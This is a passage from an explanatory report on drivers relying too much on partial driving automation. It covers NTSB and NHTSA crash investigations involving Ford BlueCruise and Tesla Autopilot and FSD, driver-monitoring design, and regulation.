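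### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had lowered the limit from 55 to 45 mph, and her Ford was doing 72.4 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

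The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis at some point, which may have made her impairment worse. A photograph that the car took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. It was probably a phone, but investigators never got access to her phone, and its network records show no call or text at that moment.

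She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. Because the road curved, she could have seen the Elantra for at most about five seconds before reaching it at her speed, compared with nearly eight seconds at 45 mph. A Hyundai Genesis in front of her may have blocked her view for part of that time. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford stored only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, so investigators couldn't tell when the Genesis moved out of the way.

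The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver still had an adequate opportunity to respond. Its reasoning is more convincing for someone driving at the speed limit. The NTSB says such a driver would probably have had enough time to see the Elantra and at least begin to avoid it. An alert driver at 72 mph might also have crashed, though probably less violently.

According to the NTSB, the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her misusing BlueCruise and relying on it too much. It also found that her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit it.

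| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact, and limit | 74.7 mph, 70 mph | 72.4 mph, 45 mph |
| Deaths | One | Two |
| Probable distraction | Directions on the central screen | Phone at the top of the wheel |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| How the car rated the driver in the last five seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
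| Signs that the Ford driver had been drinking | None | Blood alcohol about twice the legal standard |
| Braking or evasive steering before impact, by driver or car | None | None |

### Faults in Ford's design

In both crashes, the Ford's camera rated a distracted driver as attentive. In San Antonio, this was because the five-second warning timer restarted whenever the driver looked at the road for even 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without getting a warning. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

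The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run hands-free in roadworks with a lower speed limit, with emergency braking switched off, and without the form of cruise control that reads speed limits. In Philadelphia, that cruise control would have held the car to 65 mph at most if it had read the 45 mph signs. The car was going faster, so the cruise control was either off or had not read the signs. The NTSB objected to the 20 mph margin above the limit as well, because it was too large.

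Emergency braking did nothing in either crash. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, and the car didn't request a collision warning until the last fifth of a second. This wasn't a malfunction. The Ford's braking had done well in safety organisations' tests against stationary cars, but those tests only went up to about 50 mph, and both crashes happened at over 70. The NTSB thinks the system would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the car had been going 45.

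A new US standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness. To do that, a car must start braking at least 146 feet away. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in San Antonio had braked from that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. In a study of rear-end collisions that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. However, above 62 mph the standard requires only that the brakes come on before impact, so a car that meets it might brake too late to make much difference.

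BlueCruise's driver camera and its limits on where hands-free mode could run were improvements on the systems in earlier crashes. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems.

### Williston and Mountain View

The crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 was one of two earlier Tesla crashes that shaped how investigators think about over-reliance. A Model S on Autopilot hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and according to the NTSB, the car detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. A hand resting lightly on the wheel may not register, so he could have been holding it for longer. Even so, the crash showed that a driver could use partial automation for most of a trip while giving the car almost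 no sign of being ready to take over.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked car makers to prevent their systems from running in conditions they weren't designed for. It also asked them to find a better way of checking drivers' attention than measuring force on the wheel.

In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a barrier where the road divided. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone, which the NTSB calls a clear example of intentional misuse. The car steered into danger, whereas the cars in Williston and both Ford crashes failed to respond to something in their way. A driver who assumed that the automation could only fail by not reacting would have been wrong.

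The NTSB has named inattention or distraction due to over-reliance as a cause in every Level 2 crash it has investigated. But the agency investigates only a handful of crashes and chooses them partly for what might be learned from them, so they aren't a representative sample.

### NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA studied many more crashes than the NTSB, but in less detail. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes of Teslas with Autopilot through August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

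| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface, such as a wet one | 145 | 31% |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 24% |

The 211 frontal crashes, which resemble those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, are the best evidence of over-reliance. The 111 drivers who accidentally switched off the steering made a different mistake, believing that Autopilot was steering when it wasn't. They may have understood accurately what it could do. Some of the 145 drivers on slippery roads may have trusted Autopilot too much, since Tesla advised against using it in such conditions, but an attentive driver can also slide off a wet road.

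NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of help and was easy to switch on, but did too little to make sure they were watching. It said a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 and agreed that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Those crashes killed 14 people, so both 13 and 14 appear in accounts of the investigation. News coverage in 2024 also reported 29 deaths, which is everyone who died in the 956 crashes, including the crashes NHTSA set aside. Fourteen is the better estimate of deaths connected with misuse, because the 29 include people whose deaths may have had nothing to do with Autopilot.

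### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's later investigations of Tesla focus mostly on what the car does wrong rather than on whether the driver is watching. In October 2024 the agency began examining how Full Self-Driving copes with glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind the cameras the system depends on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no warning that the cameras' view was impaired until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

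Tesla estimated that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

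A Level 2 driver is supposed to notice fog without being warned. But a driver who has learned from experience that the car gives a warning when visibility is too poor for its sensors may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the sensors are working. In that case, the missing warning would be a fault in itself and would also cause over-reliance.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The 58 reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua article that Sina reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Drivers have very little time to step in when the car makes these mistakes, especially if they wait for it to act, as the drivers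 who crashed in Gothenburg did.

Four more fatal crashes were reported in autumn 2026, but the public can learn little from them so far. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the central reservation of a highway and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases found in federal records. In all four, Tesla had reported that one of its systems was engaged, but the published records leave out the details that would show what the system and the driver were doing.

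### Katy, and what it means for a system to be "on"

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a report that the automation was on. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving-assistance system (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). NHTSA announced an investigation three days later. It has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes linked to driver assistance since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026).

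In July, federal investigators from the NTSB said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) describes the finding as confirmation that he had overridden Full Self-Driving.

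The driver's statement may have been honest. A driver can switch on a system, override it with a pedal and still believe the system is driving. He may also have pressed the wrong pedal, which the finding about the accelerator doesn't rule out. But counting the crash in June as a failure of Tesla's software would probably have been wrong.

Other crashes raise the same difficulty. George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, was also pressing the accelerator, and the driver of the Xiaomi SU7 in China had taken over a few seconds before hitting the barrier. NHTSA's reporting rule covers any crash in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. This is sensible for a regulator, because otherwise crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact would go unrecorded. But counts of crashes "involving" automation therefore include some in which a person was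 in control.

### How investigators infer over-reliance

A car's data doesn't directly record over-reliance. Investigators can establish that the system was on and that the driver looked away or didn't respond, but they have to infer that the driver looked away because the system was on.

In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB based this inference on the driver's long looks at the screen, the two earlier warnings, his failure to brake or steer, and signs that he understood BlueCruise. He had bought the Ford new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He was clearly over-reliant in the sense that he didn't monitor the system properly, but that doesn't explain why he didn't. People also look at navigation screens in cars that can't steer themselves.

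Studies of other drivers on real roads, including the one by Morando and colleagues, have found that people look away for longer with partial automation on. Without lane centring, it would also be hard to spend half of a 30-second stretch at 75 mph looking at a screen. So BlueCruise probably made this driver's inattention worse, but we can't be sure that he would have seen the Honda without it.

The inference is weaker for the Philadelphia crash. The driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone at three in the morning, and people in that state crash ordinary cars too. About 30% of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 happened in crashes involving alcohol impairment. The NTSB says her disengagement was "at least partially" due to over-reliance, noting that she had already received one warning for looking away and then apparently held her phone where the camera wouldn't detect it.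 If she did so on purpose, she knew that the car required her to watch the road and trusted it enough not to. But she may have held the phone there because it was comfortable.

The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it has investigated. If so, better instructions alone would probably not have prevented these crashes. But the agency says elsewhere that it could not determine how familiar the driver in the Philadelphia crash was with BlueCruise, so the evidence does not support the claim for that crash.

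The NTSB interviewed neither of the Ford drivers, and its account doesn't cover how well they thought they drove or how much control they felt they had. We therefore can't learn from the crashes whether drivers who overrate themselves are more likely to rely too much on automation. Looking only at crashes also leaves out the trips on which someone looked at a screen just as often but nothing was in the way.

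### Crashes that never reach the records

NHTSA has required manufacturers to report Level 2 crashes since July 2021. The rule applies if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

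By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine other makers had filed fewer than ten each. Partial automation is also common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large makers other than Tesla, 54% had lane centring and so would have been capable of Level 2.

Most of the difference probably reflects how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports began that way. Ford's cars also send data, but not whether the airbags deployed, so Ford relies mostly on drivers to tell it. A company that learns about fewer of its cars' crashes would look safer in these records, so Tesla's 85% is poor evidence that its cars crash more than others.

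Tesla's reports may be incomplete too. The company told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving Full Self-Driving, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal low-visibility crash in June 2024, seven months after it happened.

Even when investigators know about a crash, the data may be missing. US rules don't require cars to record whether partial automation was on. The module that should have stored BlueCruise's data in San Antonio recorded nothing about the crash, and investigators never found out why. They needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera system's supplier to get the data on where the driver was looking. Without that help, the NTSB says, neither it nor the police could have determined that BlueCruise was running in either crash. Some crashes involving partial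 automation have presumably been recorded as ordinary crashes.

In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that new cars with partial automation notify their makers of serious crashes and record what the system was doing. Since 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems.

### Is partial automation safer or more dangerous overall?

We can't tell how dangerous a system is from a count of deaths unless we also know how many miles people drove with it on. NHTSA connected 14 deaths with misuse of Autopilot, about as many as ordinary US driving causes in 1.4 billion miles. Whether 14 is high or low depends on how that distance compares with the miles owners drove on Autopilot. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report the miles driven with these systems on. NHTSA never did, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the request as unsatisfied.

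For years, Tesla has said in its quarterly safety reports that its cars travel several times as far between crashes with Autopilot on as the average American car does. The main problem with this comparison is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

As an invented example, suppose ordinary cars crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and a quarter of their miles are on motorways. In 4 million miles, they would have 0.5 crashes on motorways and 6 on other roads, or about one crash every 615,000 miles overall. Now suppose drivers use an automated system only on motorways.

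| Effect of the system on motorway crashes | Miles per crash with the system on | Compared with the average for all roads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more crashes | 1.33 million | 2.2 times as far |
| No effect | 2 million | 3.3 times as far |
| 50% fewer crashes | 4 million | 6.5 times as far |

A system that made motorway driving 50% more dangerous would still look more than twice as safe as the average car across all roads. Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off doesn't solve this problem, because drivers switch it off when they leave the motorway. Separating the figures by type of road would help a great deal, but drivers may still choose to use the automation in easier traffic or better weather, and they take over when driving becomes difficult. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and most have emergency braking.

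A fairer method is to compare similar cars with and without partial automation, wherever people drive them. The NTSB describes a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS that compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 in this way. The comparison cars had crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking, which earlier research had found to reduce crashes, so the benefit of those features wouldn't be attributed to partial automation. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, Cicchino did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation, and concluded that it is mainly a convenience.

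That is the best evidence here against the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction because it compared cars with and without the system, rather than driving with it on and off. In the example above, only one crash in 13 happens on a motorway. If every owner used the system for all their motorway driving, a fifth fewer or a fifth more motorway crashes would change their total by only 1.5%. Studies of insurance claims have the same problem, because an insurer may know what equipment a car has but usually not whether it was on.

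The cars in Cicchino's study are also old by now. Newer systems steer for longer without help and handle more situations, so the result may not apply to them. Research has not shown a net benefit or a net harm from the systems on sale today. The NTSB says only that the safety benefits of Level 2 beyond those of emergency braking and collision warnings are questionable. Its investigations give strong reasons to fix particular faults, such as a timer that a glance of a fifth of a second can reset, whether or not the systems improve safety overall.

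## What keeps drivers attentive when the car is steering?

Makers of partly automated cars rely mainly on sensors that monitor the driver and warnings when the driver seems inattentive. Warnings change behaviour, but in a month-long study of new Autopilot users, drivers mostly learned to respond faster, not to stay attentive. Sharing the steering between driver and car may also help, as may limiting the roads and speeds at which the system can be used, but there is less evidence for these measures.

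### How a car judges attention

A car can check the driver's hands, eyes or both. Most steering-wheel sensors measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. On a straight road, a driver can hold the wheel while applying almost no torque, so the sensor may miss their hands. Other wheels have touch sensors, which avoid this mistake. Neither kind detects where the driver is looking.

A cabin camera keeps drivers attentive when the car is steering. Ford's camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. Its software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, instrument panel, central screen or footwell, and counts only glances at the windscreen as attentive.

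Even an accurate camera can't detect what a driver is thinking about. The drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track had their eyes on the road, so they would have passed a camera check. Ford's camera also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. According to the NTSB, Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on changes in the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand. It can't help when the car is steering, which is probably when a driver is most likely to nod off.

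Warnings usually start gently and become harder to ignore. In the Ford, a driver who has looked away for five seconds gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds later. The sound then becomes continuous, and the car adds a vibration or another warning the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

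Mueller, Gershon and colleagues explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that designers make the first alerts mild to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking hard. This delays stronger alerts, and a car at 70 mph travels about 250 metres in eight seconds.

### Two weaknesses in Ford's camera system

After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB tested whether Ford's system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. In November 2024, investigators sat a driver in a stationary Mustang Mach-E and matched his position to the photograph the car had taken before the crash. He looked at a series of markers while they read off the gaze zone the software assigned to each.

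When the driver had no phone, the software chose the right zone for every marker. When he looked at a phone in his line of sight to the road, the software recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time. The test involved only one driver in a parked car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

The other weakness was that a 0.2-second glance could reset the alert timer. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the central screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Each was within the two-second limit that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for a single look at an in-car device, but they were dangerous because he looked at the road so little between them.

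Euro NCAP's standard, which a car must meet for a top safety rating, adds up a driver's short glances away from the road. The table compares this standard with Ford's 2022 system and with what the NTSB wants.

| | Ford BlueCruise, 2022 | Euro NCAP | NTSB recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds | Warnings timed to minimise looking away, no figure given |
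| Repeated short looks | Not counted together | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 | Warning for looks that add up over a prolonged period |
| Look ahead that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | No figure given |
| Phone in the line of sight | Can count as looking ahead | System must detect phone use | System must tell it apart from looking at the road |

The European standard might not have saved the Honda's driver in San Antonio. Its three-second limit would have triggered both of the Ford driver's warnings earlier, probably by two seconds or more, but the last warning came eight seconds before the crash. If he then looked at the road for two full seconds, the count would have restarted and couldn't have reached ten seconds again before the impact. If he never looked up for that long, the stricter system might have warned him again. The car's records don't cover that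 moment.

### Do reminders and lockouts change behaviour?

In Mueller and colleagues' month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users, the cars monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque, because Tesla did not yet use the cabin camera for Autopilot. The reminders began with a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen, then escalated to one beep, two beeps, and finally a continuous tone, when the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

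The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, or one every 3.2 miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage, after about three seconds on average.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is less impressive than it looks. Lockouts also surprised some drivers. Two tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after losing it, although everyone in the study had received an hour and a half of training.

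Reminders had a modest effect on where drivers kept their hands. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the car issues a reminder after detecting no force on the wheel for a while, and drivers put their hands back from time to time without prompting.

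In 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. The researchers counted any touch, so some of these drivers may have had little control of the car. Even so, a driver who already has a hand on the wheel and gets a message to apply force to it may reasonably conclude that the reminders have little to do with safety.

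Mueller and colleagues take from the results that people learn what a system enforces, which they find encouraging. These drivers learned to respond to the torque sensor. With a good camera, they might learn to look up often and for long enough to notice a hazard. The study can't confirm that. It also had no group driving without reminders, so it doesn't show how much worse people would have behaved without them.

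Lockouts must also last long enough to matter. George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, could end his by shifting into park.

### The Tesla recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023, after NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot. It sent owners an over-the-air software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers using the automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The suspension carries over to later trips, which closes the gap that McGee's case exposed.

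In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

NHTSA identified 20 crashes of updated cars, but the update may still have prevented others. To measure its effect, the agency would need to compare crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. The optional part of the update is easier to criticise, because drivers who don't want to be supervised are the most likely to decline it and need it most.

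In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress called on NHTSA to act against misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### Sharing the steering

Some designers try to reduce the need for warnings by keeping drivers involved. Lane centring is "cooperative" if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. A driver overtaking a lorry can then move to the far side of the lane and feel the system's small corrections through the wheel. With a non-cooperative system, the same movement switches lane centring off.

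*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 US owners of cars with partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative at the time, and Tesla's and General Motors' were not. The owners watched three videos of their own make's system driving on a motorway. In the first, the road ahead was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were driving close to the lane line. In the third, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane before the car overtook it. The table gives some of the owners' answers, and its last three rows are about the swerving pickup.

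| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer to let the system handle things on its own | 76% | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Think they would steer better than the system | 33% | 39% | 45% | 41% |

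After adjustment for what people said they would do without the system, owners of cooperative systems were 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side. In the two videos with the pickup, they were 40% and 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel. On the clear road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would drive hands-free.

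The owners were answering questions about imagined driving, and few of any make said they would leave the wheel alone beside a swerving trailer. The comparison also involves only two makes on each side, so some other difference between the cars or their buyers could explain the result. Most owners in all four groups believed their system was cooperative, whether or not it was. If the design influenced their answers, it must have done so through habit or the feel of the wheel, because most Tesla and GM owners didn't know how their cars behaved.

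The Delft simulator experiment gives the idea some support, since drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering. But drivers benefit only if they are holding the wheel. BlueCruise is cooperative, yet the photograph from the San Antonio crash indicates that the driver wasn't touching the wheel.

Drivers who are more confident in their own steering than in the car's seem to want to rely less on automation. In the survey, owners who thought they drove better than their system were more likely to want to take part in the steering, while those who thought the system was better preferred to leave it alone. Lee and Moray's factory operators behaved in much the same way. The survey recorded only what owners said they wanted, and not whether the more confident ones watched the road more closely.

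A more radical idea is to make lane centring less precise. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield to the driver more easily and let the car wander a little within its lane. Drivers notice the imperfection and stay more engaged. However, such a system would feel worse than competitors' systems, and about two-thirds or more of the owners of each make prefer the car to handle things on its own.

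### Limits on roads and speeds

A car can restrict where its automation runs without judging the driver's state of mind. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped highways, and the NTSB praises this design because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying the manual. Such a limit would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on a road with a stop sign. It did not prevent the San Antonio or Philadelphia crashes, which happened on roads Ford had approved.

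Limiting speed would have helped more in Philadelphia. A driver who looks away for five seconds covers 161 metres at 72 mph and 100 metres at 45 mph. The faster car also has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy to lose before it stops, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The NTSB suggests that a system could allow less speeding in roadworks or warn inattentive drivers sooner there.

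A rule holding the car to the speed limit would apply only while the automation was on, so drivers could still go faster by hand. They may object to the limit when everyone around them is going faster, and a slow car in fast traffic can be a hazard. But it is hard to see why a system that has trouble detecting stopped cars at 70 mph should run at 113 mph.

### Training and displays

Training can correct a false belief, such as that BlueCruise will slow down for any stationary car, but it is less likely to prevent inattention. Despite their training, the new Autopilot users became less attentive around reminders over the month, and many of the Gothenburg drivers waited for the car to act. The NTSB considers directives and warnings of limited use, because drivers keep revising their understanding of the system as they use it.

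Owners often misunderstand even the basic rules. In the survey on cooperative steering, 45% of Tesla owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, which Autopilot did not permit. Meanwhile, 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners didn't know they could drive hands-free for long stretches, although both companies advertise it. A short lesson could correct these misunderstandings, but buyers don't have to take one before they buy the car.

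A display could help by showing the driver what the system has and hasn't detected. If the screen shows an empty lane and there is a broken-down car in it, an attentive driver knows not to wait for the car to react. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) tested a related idea with 59 people in a simulator. Drivers who were shown how confident the car was in its ability to keep driving took control faster when needed, but also spent more time looking away from the road.

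If a display of the car's confidence is accurate, it helps calibrate the driver's trust, because the driver relaxes when the car is driving well and gets ready to take over when it isn't. But a car that has failed to detect an obstacle may also fail to detect that anything is wrong. In the San Antonio crash, a confidence display might have shown high confidence until the impact. A display of what the sensors have detected doesn't rely on the car's estimate of its own performance, but the driver has to look away from the road to see it and then compare it with the road.

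### Annoyance and privacy

Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year on Autopilot and got reminders at the same rate as the people in the month-long study would get about 3,800 a year. According to the research Mueller and colleagues review, regular users mostly find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more. Lockouts are partly meant to be disliked, since a penalty that nobody minds won't change behavior much. The dislike becomes a problem when the sensor is wrong, because the driver then learns to resent the system.

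Drivers annoyed by strict monitoring may switch the automation off, but they may be no less safe driving by hand, because research hasn't established that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking does prevent crashes, so switching it off would make drivers less safe. A maker that wants strict monitoring can therefore apply it to the automated steering and leave emergency braking on regardless. The NTSB wants Ford to go further and require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is running.

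Many people don't want a camera filming them in their own car. A system can judge where a driver is looking without keeping the pictures, and the Ford's camera module kept only a few seconds of data and one photograph, after a crash or a sudden stop. But Ford also collects driving data remotely, including alerts for looking away from the road. Owners must agree to this when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep the feature.

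Safety investigators want more recording. Without the camera data, the NTSB couldn't have learned that the San Antonio driver was looking at his screen. An insurer or an opposing lawyer could also be interested in those records. Rules on who may see them would address part of the objection while preserving investigators' access, but some drivers will dislike the camera no matter who can see the data.

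### Rules and ratings

Unlike the United States, Europe regulates driver monitoring. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether the driver or the car is steering. UN Regulation 171, which many countries outside the United States apply, specifically covers Level 2 systems. It requires them to monitor whether drivers are engaged, escalate their warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

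Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but carmakers want high star ratings. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has also tested how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Carmakers can therefore earn credit for fixing the hazard in the two Ford crashes, and the fix would help even drivers who aren't watching the road.

In the United States, IIHS has rated the safeguards on partial automation since 2024. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects someone holding an object like a phone, and how easily a driver could fool it. Nearly all the ratings for driver monitoring were poor, according to Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask'*. *Consumer Reports* publishes its own ratings, and the two organisations have disagreed about some cars. Neither they nor NHTSA's rating programme tests adaptive cruise control.

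On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that meets the standard in the table above, and asked Ford to redesign its own monitoring system. It asked the US transport department for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what a system can do. It also repeated an earlier request that all new cars have technology to detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. The NTSB asked for answers within 90 days, but it can't compel anyone to act.

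The NTSB's earlier requests have had mixed results. In 2020, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied. NHTSA has carried out research and presented some initial results in November 2025. It told the NTSB that it could write a standard without SAE's help, but it had not done so when the NTSB published its report in March 2026.

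### Should cars need a supervisor at all?

If people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, one solution is to remove the need for them to watch it. They could steer by hand, with emergency braking and lane-departure prevention in the background, or ride in a car like Waymo's that needs no supervisor. Mueller and colleagues note that those two background features address the same kinds of motorway crash as partial automation. The features also leave the driver with plenty to do, so giving up partial automation would reduce convenience but perhaps reduce safety little or not at all.

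The argument has limits. A driverless taxi is no use to someone who lives outside its service area. Lane centring may also leave some people less tired after a long drive, and studies of crash rates could easily miss a modest benefit like this.

Carmakers, however, are developing systems that will leave drivers with nothing to do for longer stretches. Ford announced in December 2026 that its next BlueCruise will drive from motorway entry to exit, including interchanges, while the driver supervises, as Levin reported in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. Ford says the system prepares the way for door-to-door driving, and other makers are also developing rivals to Full Self-Driving, according to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. The NTSB cites a finding that drivers did more unrelated tasks with a later generation of one maker's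 system, which could steer for longer without help.

At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help, but must then take back control. Drivers vary a great deal in how quickly they can do this. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Most of these experiments gave drivers an urgent reason to act.

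In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take back control of a simulated car when nothing was urgent. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slower drivers presumably took their time because they could. Still, a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, so designers can't plan only for the average driver.

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being ready to drive. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

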